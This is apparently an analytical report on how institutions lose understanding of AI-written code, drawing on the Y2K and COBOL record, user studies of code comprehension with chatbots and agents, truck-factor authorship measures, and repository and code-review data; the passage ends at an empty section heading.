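The share of federal agencies' most important systems that could handle the new dates rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999. The remaining faults were mostly small. Oregon paid some welfare clients a day late, and contractors for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099.

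The Senate committee counted hundreds of problems in the United States and abroad, but no serious disruption. It said nobody would ever know how many problems there were, since companies and governments had no incentive to report faults they could quietly fix. It listed 32 countries that officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described some there.

At least one of the faults did serious harm. In January 2000, a laboratory computer system in nine British hospitals began to get patients' dates of birth wrong after working perfectly for ten years. More than 150 pregnant women received the wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. According to Thomas, the fault was discovered only because a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusual number of babies had the condition. The doctors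 had no reason to distrust a system that had always been right. Rosenberg had worried about this kind of unjustified trust twenty years earlier.

Repairs could also cause faults. According to Thomas, the Pentagon's own faulty fix caused a loss of data from a US satellite intelligence system that lasted two and a half hours and took days to fully correct. The Senate committee warned that repairing one section of a program often introduces defects in another.

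The episode is close to a best case for recovering lost knowledge. Institutions knew the deadline years in advance, and almost all of them had the same problem, so they could share tools and advice. They also had a narrow question to answer. A programmer can find where a program uses dates without understanding its whole theory in Naur's sense, and can repair a fee calculation without learning why the bank charges the fee.

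### A two-digit year and its repair

Suppose a bank made a ten-year loan in 1995, to be repaid in 2005. Its records store the two years as 95 and 05. To find the length of the loan, the program subtracts 95 from 05 and gets minus 90 years.

The thorough repair was to store all four digits. The bank would have to convert every record and change every program that read one, along with any outside company's programs that exchanged data with them. A cheaper repair, called windowing, left the records alone and added a rule to the programs for guessing the century. The rule needs a dividing number, known as the pivot. With a pivot of 50, the program works as follows:

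- It reads 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049.
- It reads 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999.

So 49 means 2049 and 50 means 1950. The loan now runs from 1995 to 2005, and the program correctly gets ten years.

The repair works only for dates from 1950 to 2049, but nothing in the records indicates this limit. In 2020 the bank sells a 30-year mortgage that ends in 2050. The record stores the end year as 50, which the program reads as 1950, so it treats the new mortgage as 70 years overdue. The failure comes 30 years before 2050 because the program has to look ahead to the end of the mortgage. By 2020 the programmers who chose the pivot may have retired. Their successors find the number 50 in the code, perhaps in hundreds of places, and cannot tell which are pivots and which are something else, such as a $50 fee.

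The problem gets worse when institutions exchange data. If an insurer chose a pivot of 20 and the bank chose 50, the insurer's program reads the year 35 as 1935 and the bank's reads it as 2035, though each applies its own rule correctly. Thomas points out that companies had to agree on the same range along a whole supply chain, and that programmers could easily overlook a place that needed changing. Some used a sliding window, whose pivot moves forward every year. This postpones the problem as long as the data never span more than a century.

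Joho the Blog's *Y2K's 1% solution* (2020) relays an estimate from *New Scientist* that 80% of Y2K repairs used windowing. Some programmers had chosen 20 as the pivot, which gave their programs another twenty years, and in January 2020 a number of systems treated the new year as 1920. The best-known failure from that week may have had a different cause. New York's parking meters stopped taking card payments, and Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* (2020) grouped them with the windowing failures. City officials said that the payment software had an end date of 1 January 2020, which the manufacturer never changed. Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all* (2020) cautioned that no outsider knew whether this was a Y2K-type fault. Even when a failure was public and the manufacturer was still in business, it could be hard to establish why a program contained a particular date.

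The programmers who added these windows understood what they were doing. They had just spent months uncovering one unwritten rule, that every year begins with 19, and under time pressure they replaced it with another. Thomas says no one knows how many windowed systems are still due to fail.

### Was the effort needed?

The quiet start to 2000 led many people to conclude that the danger had been imaginary. The Australian economist John Quiggin, a sceptic in print since 1998, made the most careful case for this in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004). He accepted that the repairs prevented some minor problems but argued that most of the money was wasted, and that institutions should have waited for programs to go wrong and then repaired them, a policy known as "fix on failure".

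Part of his evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, Italy's official committee did not meet until February 1999, and neither suffered much. He also used forecasts from the consultancy Gartner, which had promoted concern about the date. Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, as companies began to handle dates in 2000, and most of the rest during 2000. That implied about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Quiggin reasoned that since no critical system had failed in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

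Defenders of the work have answers to the first point. An article in The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on computers and had more practice at coping with failures. Late starters could also buy tools that earlier ones had paid to develop. The Senate committee added that some countries had set their computers' clocks back, which hid the problem without solving it, and that others had extra staff on hand or switched to manual work. These explanations are plausible, but they fit Italy, a rich country, less well than Russia, and most of them came after the event.

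Quiggin's second argument proves less than it seems to. By 1999 many owners of critical systems had already repaired them, which partly explains why there were few failures that year. The low number of failures might have justified spending less from then on, but it could not show what would have happened if nobody had begun repairs. Neither side has a proper comparison, and Quiggin rightly complains that governments that had spent billions never tried to evaluate the results.

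He is probably right about much of the money. Analysts had expected 2 to 3% of the chips built into equipment to fail, but by late 1999 testing pointed to 0.001%. Thomas, who made his living from the repairs, admits that some suppliers forced customers to replace equipment that contained no clock. The case against repairing old business programs is much weaker, because subtracting 95 from 05 gives the wrong answer every time. Waiting for a failure also works only if somebody notices it. Customers complain quickly about a bill for 100 years of video rental, which one New York shop issued, but the women with the wrong screening results had no way to know that they should complain.

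For the comparison with AI-written code, the work's success matters more than its cost. People who had not written the programs found the dates in them and changed them without breaking very much. If Quiggin is right that they could have waited and repaired the faults one by one, this kind of knowledge was even easier to recover than one would guess from the spending.

### Five predictions

Old benefit systems faced a much more sudden test in spring 2020, when US unemployment claims broke all records and Congress extended benefits to new groups of workers. Many state systems crashed or paid people months late. Navarrete found that card spending fell 2.8 percentage points more in states whose benefit systems still used COBOL than in other states, and that the share of claims delayed by more than 70 days rose 2.1 points more. How much COBOL contributed is disputed, because he used the language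 only as a marker for old systems in general, and The Century Foundation's *Tardy Stimulus Action Causes Pandemic Unemployment Benefit Delays* (2021) traced a later round of delays to Congress passing its extensions late.

Taken together, the COBOL record supports five predictions about AI-maintained code.

1. Systems keep working in ordinary use after understanding has gone. Before the pandemic and outside recessions, the COBOL states actually had a smaller share of badly delayed claims than the states with newer systems. A long run of normal service is therefore poor evidence that anyone understands a program. An institution that stops reading its AI-written code should expect nothing much to happen for some time, and its managers may take this as a sign that they were right to stop.

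2. The cost appears when rules must change fast. In 2020 policymakers would have liked to replace a larger share of each worker's lost wages, but they knew that the states would need a long time to reprogram their systems for that. According to Navarrete, who had this from an adviser to the Speaker of the House, Congress instead gave everyone an extra $600 a week, and most recipients ended up with more than they had earned at work. The old software had in effect limited which laws Congress could pass. The states had to cope with record numbers of claims at the same time, so the episode can't isolate the cost of changing the rules. Like the history of OS/360, the COBOL record contradicts Weizenbaum's claim that such systems are immune to change, but it does suggest that change becomes slow and expensive.

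3. The code becomes the only record of the rules. The pivot of 50 and the year that meant "stop reading here" are small examples, and Brown feared the same for the business rules of a whole bank. Such a record settles what the program will do, but not which of those things the institution wants. Aldana observed in TechRadar that old systems are full of workarounds for the limitations of other systems, and that anyone who translates them line by line into a modern language copies the workarounds too.

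4. People can recover understanding, at a price, while the source is readable and readers exist. Both conditions have already failed in places. Some organisations had lost source code by 1997. In 2020 several states looked for COBOL programmers and could not find enough, even after some came out of retirement. At the IRS, thousands of staff resigned or retired early during 2025, and GAO warned that such losses threatened the agency's ability to prepare its systems for the filing season and put changes in tax law into effect. The year 2000 work also shows that good tools can bring the price down sharply within a few years.

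5. Growing dependence postpones replacement. The IRS's main file of individual taxpayers is over 60 years old and touches hundreds of the agency's other applications, according to Government Executive (2026). The agency had been trying to replace it for well over a decade when it suspended two projects that were essential to the job, in order to move staff to higher priorities, as GAO found. An inspector general's report, covered in TechRadar's *The IRS has loads of legacy IT*, counted 107 old IRS systems due for retirement, only two of which had plans for switching them off. At Bank of New York Mellon the work done by the mainframes was growing by 10% a year, at which rate it doubles in about seven years. Computerworld's *Brain drain* put it at more than 17 times the largest workload that Gartner thought a company could move to other machines.

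The fifth prediction has the most exceptions. By 2020, 22 states had moved their unemployment systems off COBOL, and the US Postal Service had completely rebuilt its systems during the year 2000 work. The IRS has at least improved its planning. In August 2022, three of its nine modernisation projects involving an old system included a plan for what to do with that system, and by September 2024 ten of fifteen did, according to GAO. Dependence makes replacement harder and gives managers a good reason to leave it to their successors, but money and a deadline can overcome both obstacles. Cost was part of the reason some states had not replaced their systems earlier.

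### Where the comparison could break

COBOL programs and AI-maintained code differ in at least five ways that could make these predictions wrong.

- Nobody may ever have understood the AI-written code. Institutions could call COBOL programmers back from retirement, but in this case there might be nobody to call.

- The gap can open in months. COBOL's owners lost their understanding over decades and could see retirements coming, whereas a team with coding agents can fall behind its own program before the first version is finished.

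- The maintainer is a rented model. The company that supplies it can change it or withdraw it, and the institution has no former employee to telephone.

- AI can also read code at scale. If it reads well enough, the price in the fourth prediction could fall much further than it did in the 1990s, although one IRS employee complained to Government Executive in 2026 that managers were "shoving AI at us" before the right tools had arrived.

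- Tests, prompts and logs may survive. Greenspan left almost nothing to explain his programs, but a coding agent's instructions and working notes can be stored automatically, and an institution that keeps them may have a second record of its rules besides the code.

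## Experiments on how well people understand AI-written code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well people know code they produced with AI. The 35 participants, who were students, academic staff and professional developers, looked for errors in code they had written themselves, code they had produced with a chatbot and code they had never seen.

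### Finding planted errors

Each participant worked with three small Java programming tasks: removing the line break at the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. They wrote the code for one task, used the chatbot for another, and only read the description of the third. The researchers told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency, so that nobody would examine the code unusually closely. Once the solutions passed a set of checks, the researchers planted four errors in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made program for the third task. The participant then had to find the errors without running the code or asking the chatbot.

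People found 88.5% of the errors in their own code, 80% in the chatbot code and 66.9% in the unseen code. Oertel and colleagues also estimated the time taken to find each error, using a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks. The estimates were 32.5 seconds in self-written code, 41.6 seconds in chatbot code and 87.2 seconds in unseen code. Compared with self-written code, the extra time for chatbot code was about a sixth of the extra time for unseen code. The size of the difference between self-written and chatbot code is uncertain, since the data are consistent with errors in self-written code taking anywhere from 1% to 38% less time to find.

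Programming took people about 14.5 minutes with the chatbot and 24.7 minutes without it, and searching for errors afterward took only half a minute longer with chatbot code. But people missed a fifth of the errors in chatbot code, compared with about a ninth in their own. A bank might care more about the missed errors than about saving ten minutes.

Planted errors are a reasonable test of understanding because the damaged program still runs. In the bank's late-fee program, someone might change "less than 32 days old" to "less than 31", or reverse a condition so that the program charges the fee only to customers who pay on time. Neither line would look odd by itself. To spot the error, a reader has to know what the program should do and work out what it does now. Researchers can plant similar errors in any program, so the three kinds of code are easy to compare.

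Memory may explain part of the result. Participants said they had remembered the original line for 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code and 34.3% of those they found in the chatbot code. Someone who remembers typing a plus sign can spot a minus without understanding the formula. Oertel and colleagues reply that the test agreed with participants' ratings of their own understanding, since each extra point on a five-point scale went with about 20% less time per error. The test also left out the part of Naur's theory that institutions lose most easily, which is knowing why a rule exists and whether anybody still wants it. Participants didn't need that knowledge because they had a description of the desired behaviour next to the code.

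Each task needed only one method, a single named block of code, and three participants expected the gap to grow with larger tasks. The chatbot was also weak by current standards. It was a compressed version of Qwen3-32B, run on the researchers' own machines with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Given only the description of the grading task, it failed to solve it on the first try in all ten attempts. Participants had to correct it, and several said that making mistakes had taught them where to look for errors later. A stronger model would give people less reason to look at the code, but it might also write code closer to what they expect, which could make the code easier to understand.

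### Agents and unfamiliar code

A coding agent takes over more of the work than a chatbot does. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses in which players place two symbols per turn. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both groups had AI help, so the comparison isolates the effect of having the AI write the code.

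The students then answered 12 questions about their own code from memory, such as which functions it contained, what a given snippet was for and how changing the snippet would affect the site. Agent users had built more accurate games in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average agent user scored lower than nearly four-fifths of the chatbot users.

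Afterwards everyone had 20 minutes to add features, including a reset button, with only the limited chatbot to help. Agent users did little better than the others, though most had started from better code. They did worse than the others once the analysis adjusted for the accuracy of the first version, so Balepur and colleagues concluded that the better code and weaker understanding largely offset each other. This is weaker evidence than the quiz, because the agent had influenced how accurate the first versions were, so students with equally accurate first versions may have differed in other ways.

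Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to maintenance work in *Faster but Not Wiser*. They gave 15 graduate students about 3,800 lines of an unfamiliar sports application and asked them to add one feature without AI, then another with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the task in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 out of 13 tests, up from 4.2. Their average score on questions about the application barely changed, from 7.9 to 7.3 out of 15.

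A study of 15 people could easily miss a real change in either direction. The fixed order makes the result a little more informative, because the students had spent half an hour in the same application before they got Copilot and should have known it better the second time. They may, however, also have been tired by then.

Some students' code passed many of the tests even though they understood little of it. One passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer, but scored 5 out of 15 on the questions. Another passed nine tests but got none of the four points for predicting what would happen if someone removed a piece of the existing code. The bank's team needs this kind of prediction to decide whether it can delete the fee exemption for new accounts. Similarly, across Balepur and colleagues' whole agent group, novices understood their code less well than experts did but submitted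 code that was just as accurate, so a manager who saw only the finished code could not tell the two groups apart.

*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 participants and, according to Oertel and colleagues' summary, found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. Among the AI users, those who let the AI lead could complete their tasks but, according to Tavantzis and colleagues, were significantly less able to explain what they knew or apply it elsewhere. An average over all AI users can therefore hide a serious loss among the most dependent ones, although 21 participants are too few to show how common that is.

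### Learning to read code

The COBOL record suggests that institutions can recover lost understanding as long as they can still find people who can read the code. AI help could reduce the number of such people. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers, most of whom were freelance or professional. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none had used. Trio lets a program do several things at once, such as printing a timer while other work continues. Half of the programmers had a chat assistant that could write the full solution on request.

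Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI. The group that had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower, which is about 15% of the marks, though Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%. Assistant users had not completed the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, probably because people without the assistant had more practice. The typical programmer without the assistant ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, while the typical assistant user ran into one.

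The quiz covered the Trio library in general, not the programs people had just produced, so it measured a skill rather than comprehension debt in a particular system. The two are connected for an institution, because someone who hasn't learned to find faults will have trouble checking an agent's work on any system. Still, the programmers had about an hour and didn't need to know Trio for their jobs, and people often learn a library over months of using it.

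AI help does not always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial of 211 people in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mostly used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. It is unclear whether the result carries over to programming.

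### Habits that preserved understanding

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the people who had the assistant and sorted them into six patterns of use.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
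| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find faults or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The range is striking, but the highest score is based on two people. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also points out that participants chose their own way of working, so the more capable or curious ones may have chosen to ask more questions. The same problem affects the other studies. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the seven students who accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions, and the six who let edits through by typing the next request averaged 62%. But the careful reviewers had also done better on a web programming test before the experiment.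 Even they averaged less than the students who had written their own code, which is discouraging for institutions that rely on code review to keep their staff informed.

Other habits were also linked to how well people understood the code. Qiao and colleagues' stronger students went back to look at the code after writing some of it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the weaker students. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people who pasted in the task description and kept most of the generated lines took longer to find the planted errors. Balepur and colleagues found that people who used an agent understood their programs better when the agent had written fewer lines and fewer comments.

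Asking for explanations is less reliable than it appears in the table. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the questions, about the same as students who had copied the requirements into the prompt. In Qiao and colleagues' study, weaker students spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for stronger students. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) offers a possible reason: some participants read the AI's explanation instead of the code, and one complained of missing vital information that they would have found in the code. An explanation probably helps most when the reader then uses it, for example to fix the next error on their own.

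Across the studies, people who kept doing part of the work on the code understood more of it. But none of the researchers assigned these habits at random, so a bank that ordered its developers to review every file or ask more questions might not see the same gains.

### Do people notice the gap?

Developers can misjudge how AI affects their own work. In a 2025 trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them faster. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. In February 2026 METR announced that it was changing the experiment's design and, as Balepur and colleagues note, acknowledged problems such as selection bias. Selection bias arises when the people or tasks in a trial differ from the rest, for instance because developers who depend on AI refuse to work without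 it. The follow-up therefore could not establish how much newer tools speed up developers in general, but it did not overturn the original finding that people are poor judges of their own speed.

People seem to judge their understanding somewhat better. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, agent users rated their understanding lower than chatbot users did, and the ratings broadly matched the quiz scores. The agent users still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use. Oertel and colleagues' participants judged their understanding of particular programs less well. Twelve of the 33 said they understood their own code better than the chatbot code, three said the opposite, and 18 saw no difference.

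Oertel and colleagues' participants noticed the gap in their understanding but didn't close it. Screen recordings show that they ran and tested the chatbot's code about as much as their own, although the chatbot had saved them ten minutes that they could have spent checking it. One participant called the rest "a problem for my future self" because the tests had passed.

### When a second developer takes over

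People who maintain COBOL programs usually didn't write them. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) recreated that situation with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants submitted 76 solutions that added a feature to a web application for finding recipes, about half of them written with AI assistance. In the second phase, 75 other developers each extended a randomly assigned solution without AI.

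The second developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend the other code. That difference could easily be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. After the extension, the AI-assisted code scored 8.49 and the other code 8.44 on an automatic measure of code quality that runs from 1 to 10. The tests covered about 70% of the lines in both groups.

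One possible warning sign in the code was that 55% of developers who extended AI-assisted code made an already complicated method worse, compared with 31% of those who extended the other code. But the first group also removed such problems more often, in 20% of cases against 9%, and the second group more often introduced a different fault. These differences are not a consistent sign that the AI-assisted code was harder to maintain.

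The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to have a good chance of detecting one, but they had only 75, which made the chance slightly better than even. Nearly half of all participants took breaks or worked in several sittings, so many of the times are their own estimates. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted a working extension, and anyone who gave up because they couldn't understand the code would be missing from the results.

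The first phase wasn't randomized either. Borg and colleagues let people who liked working with AI use it, and tried to correct statistically for the larger number of Java beginners in that group. The tools dated from late 2024, and nobody handed the entire task to an agent. The first developers had mostly steered the AI and presumably understood a good deal of what they submitted. A program that an agent wrote and no person has read might be harder to take over, or it might be tidier.

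The result still bears on the COBOL comparison. None of the second developers had seen the code before, whoever wrote it, so the experiment tested whether AI-assisted code is worse to inherit than human code once the author has gone. It found no sign that it is. Balepur and colleagues tested what the author knows about the code while still working on it, and found a large loss of knowledge. Together, the two results suggest that AI brings on the COBOL situation sooner, more than it makes that situation worse, so a bank may have to treat an agent's program as inherited code from the first day.

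### Small programs and short delays

Most of the programs in these experiments had no more than a few thousand lines. The largest had about 13,000 lines and was a version of Borg and colleagues' recipe application to which one participant had added nearly 10,800 lines with AI. Wisconsin's unemployment benefits system was more than 600 times as long as that version. Someone who doesn't understand a small program can read all of it in an afternoon, so any comprehension debt is quick to repay. In a large system, people have to choose what to read, and choosing requires some understanding of the system. The experiments probably understate how much harm it does when people don't understand a system the size of Wisconsin's, but nobody has measured by how much.

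The short delay before testing may exaggerate the advantage of writing code by hand. Participants took the comprehension tests in the same session as they produced the code, when those who had written it themselves could still remember particular lines. Much of their advantage in finding planted errors came from that memory, which fades. Greenspan expected to struggle with programs he had written himself. After five years, the developer who wrote the late-fee code and the one who prompted an agent for it might understand it almost equally poorly, unless one of them had kept working on the program. On the other hand, a team that uses agents every day may add unread code faster than it forgets old code, and a two-hour experiment can't show which effect is larger.

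The experiments also tested people without the colleagues and documents that an institution can fall back on, and in most of the tests the researchers took away the AI too. Removing the AI is the right way to find out what people know themselves, and it resembles an outage or the withdrawal of a rented model. In ordinary work, though, someone maintaining an unfamiliar program would have an agent to help. A more relevant test would be whether the person and the agent can change a large system safely together, and whether the person notices when the agent's explanation is wrong. Qiao and colleagues came closest to that test. Copilot helped their students change an unfamiliar program, but did not help them predict what would break if they removed part of it.

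## Evidence from code repositories and working teams

Working teams build much larger programs than any experiment can cover, and they keep records of them for years. A repository holds a program's code and a record of every saved change (a commit), including its date and who made it. These records show who changed a file, which is only indirect evidence of who understands it.

### The truck factor

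In 1994 an employee of a US standards institute posted an imaginary death notice on the Python mailing list for Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on van Rossum. By the employee's account, Python had what programmers now call a truck factor of one. A project's truck factor is the smallest number of developers whose loss, for instance to a truck accident, would leave it without the knowledge to continue.

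Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, worked out a way to estimate this number from a project's history. They first score everyone who has changed a file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number everyone else made. Suppose Ana created a file in the bank's late-fee program and then changed it five times, and Ben changed it twice. Ana scores 4.86 and Ben 3.05. A developer counts as an author of the file if they score at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the file's highest score, so only Ana counts as an author.

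The second step removes developers one at a time, starting with the author of the most files, until the remaining developers are authors of fewer than half the files. The number removed is the truck factor.

Avelino and colleagues applied this to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website that hosts repositories. Of these, 65% had a truck factor of two or less, and a third had a truck factor of one. Linux had the highest, at 57. The result can depend heavily on which files count. Homebrew, a tool for installing software, fell from 250 to 2 when the researchers excluded its thousands of short installation recipes.

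Developers of 24 projects agreed that losing the people identified by the truck factor method would cause trouble. Those of six partly agreed, and those of 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought others could take over. Two projects had already lost their only key developer and carried on. The truck factor was therefore a rough guide even when people wrote nearly all the code. Automatically generated code had already misled the method in some projects.

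### Two teams with the same truck factor

Suppose the late-fee program has ten files and three developers. Ana wrote four files, Ben wrote three and Carla wrote three, and nobody has changed a colleague's file.

1. All three together are authors of all ten files.
2. Without Ana, the other two are authors of six files, or 60%, so the count continues.
3. Without Ben as well, Carla is the author of three files, or 30%, which is less than half. The count stops at two.

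Now suppose that each developer had a coding agent write the same files, then merged them into the shared program without reading them. The repository records each file under the name of the developer who merged it, so Ana again has four files, Ben three and Carla three. The truck factor is still two, but nobody on the team knows how any of the files work. The project is already in the condition that the truck factor is meant to warn about, even though no developer has left.

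Some tools record the agent as the author instead. The agent is then the author of all ten files, and the truck factor is one. This is more useful to the bank because it shows how much the program depends on a rented model, but the bank still can't tell whether Ana has read her four files.

Companies that brought COBOL programmers out of retirement in the 1990s used the same reasoning as the truck factor. They assumed that whoever had written a program could probably explain it, even decades later. If the bank contacts the people named in its records on the same assumption, it may find someone who never knew the answer.

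### Does authorship still say anything about understanding?

In *The Substrate Collapse* (2026), the independent researcher Brett Wheeler argued that coding agents invalidate the truck factor and related measures, which all assume that people understand the code they author. That assumption used to hold reasonably well because somebody had to write the code, and writing it usually forced them to build at least a temporary theory of it, in Naur's sense. There were exceptions, such as developers who pasted in code they did not understand. A developer using an agent is recorded as an author for merging the code, which requires no understanding of it. In Wheeler's view, the truck factor of an AI-written program still measures authorship as accurately as before, but it no longer shows who understands the code.

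Wheeler thinks that a bank can't work out who understands its code by weighting the records differently, whether it ignores the lines an agent wrote, gives more credit for changes that somebody reviewed at length, or discounts those that somebody merged too quickly to have read. A developer may have read and understood a module without ever changing it, or may have dozens of commits in code they have never read. Any pattern in the record is therefore compatible with full understanding, partial understanding or none.

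He is right about the two late-fee teams, because we can't tell them apart by any calculation from their names and file counts. But his general claim is too strong. Being recorded as the author of code never guaranteed understanding it, as Greenspan's forgotten programs show. A record is still useful if it makes understanding more likely. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people still knew code they had produced with a chatbot better than unseen code, at least on the same day. How strongly authorship indicates understanding in a real repository depends on how often people there merge code without reading it.

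Review records can supply some of the missing information. Wheeler treats the depth of review as one more way of weighting authorship, but a reviewer is normally a second person, whose work is recorded separately. If a reviewer asked why accounts less than 32 days old pay no late fee, and Ana then changed that line, at least two people have thought about the rule. These records are even better at showing where understanding is missing. Someone who approved 3,000 lines in forty seconds did not read them, and a bank could search for such approvals to find code that perhaps nobody has read. A long review is weaker evidence that someone understands the code, since the reviewer may have misunderstood it or forgotten it since.

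The bank would also have to distinguish human reviewers from automated ones, because a record marked only "reviewed" could mean that one AI system checked another's work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer merged. Within months, automated review covered more of the changes than human review did.

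Wheeler predicts that some AI-heavy systems will have a healthy truck factor but a team that scores badly on a direct measure of comprehension. He expects these teams to handle unfamiliar failures badly, with longer repairs, more calls for outside help and more first fixes that fail. He also expects the comprehension measure, but not the truck factor, to predict these problems. If the truck factor still predicts such outcomes as well as it did before AI, he says, his argument is wrong.

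Nobody can run the full test yet, because no one can measure comprehension continuously across a whole system and team. Researchers could start on half of it now by using incident records and repositories to check whether the truck factor predicts repair times. They would first have to show that the truck factor predicted them when people wrote the code, which Avelino and colleagues did not test. They could also get a rough comprehension score by asking a team to predict what a sample of its files will do, much as the experimenters did with students. Wheeler himself values measuring the right thing over measuring precisely. His prediction might still fail if agents can repair unfamiliar failures on their own, because a team that understands little may then fix them as quickly as any other.

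### Faults that stay in the code

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, collected about 302,600 commits visibly made by five AI coding tools in 6,299 public repositories. They ran static analysis, which looks for known kinds of fault without running the program, on the code before and after each commit. They then checked whether each new issue was still in the latest version.

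About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Nearly 90% of the issues were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. In one project, code written by Anthropic's Claude Code silently ignored any failure to load a file, and the maintainers fixed it within hours. In another, the coding agent Devin used a variable that did not exist. The program would crash whenever it reached that line, but the error wasn't fixed for 42 days.

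Overall, 22.7% of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track remained in the code. The share was about the same for issues over nine months old as for those under three months old, which suggests that teams either fix an issue early or leave it alone. These figures are approximate. In a sample that two of the researchers checked by hand, about one in seven reported issues was a false alarm. The study also counted an issue as gone if somebody had deleted or rewritten the file for other reasons.

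The AI tools also cleaned up old code, removing slightly more code smells than they added, but they introduced security issues about 1.5 times as often as they fixed them. Wheeler, who cites an earlier figure of nearly twice, takes this as a sign that AI does well on surface patterns and badly where the work requires a theory of the program. That may be true, but human programmers may also introduce more security issues than they fix. Liu and colleagues had no human commits for comparison, because many developers use AI without leaving a trace. The study also covers only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code in repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), so it is weak evidence about bank software.

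Static analysis detects technical debt but not comprehension debt, and this limitation matters more for the comparison with COBOL. The unexplained late-fee exemption would pass all of these checks.

### Reviewers with more to read

Several sources suggest that AI has put more pressure on code review. The most data comes from Faros, which sells a platform for measuring how engineering teams work. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* summarises a 2025 study of over 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. *AI Engineering Report 2026* covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two highest. *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, also from Faros, sets the results side by side.

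| Change with heavier AI use | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +21% | +34% |
| Changes merged per developer | +98% | +16% |
| Size of a proposed change | +154% | +51% |
| Median time in review | +91% | +441% |
| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |
| Incidents per merged change | not measured | +243% |

The two columns do not show a trend, because Faros studied different sets of companies over different periods. Within each study, changes got larger and spent longer in review. In the 2026 data, merges without any review, human or automated, rose by 31%. Faros does not give the share of changes merged without review, and part of the increase may reflect the larger number of merges.

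The incident figures are harder to interpret. Incidents per merged change rose by 243%, but incidents per month rose by only 58%, so these teams did not have three times as many failures. A single team could show both increases only if it merged less than half as many changes as before, but merges per developer went up. Faros may have drawn the two figures from different companies, or a few teams with very many incidents per change may have raised the average.

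Faros sells a remedy for the problems it reports, and it published only the measures with a statistically significant link to AI use. Teams also tended to use AI more in later quarters, when other things about their work had changed too. Faros's most dramatic number is an 861% rise in code churn, the ratio of deleted to added lines. Developers might be throwing away AI-written code that failed, clearing out old systems they never had time to replace, or returning sooner to code they had never liked. Faros concedes that it cannot tell from its data which of these explanations is right.

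Developers are more positive. In a survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, 59% of respondents said that AI had improved the quality of their code (Google, *How are developers using AI?*, 2025). Faros replies that surveys capture how developers feel but miss what happens once the code is in use. That criticism is reasonable, but Faros is a vendor and its own comparison is uncontrolled, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

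The evidence on review is stronger because researchers using a different method found much the same thing. He et al. followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. In the tenth month, the company reached its goal of doubling output. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase, and the added changes were larger than before. The load on each reviewer doubled. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* describes the same shift of work from authors to reviewers.

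### How teams come to own code they do not understand

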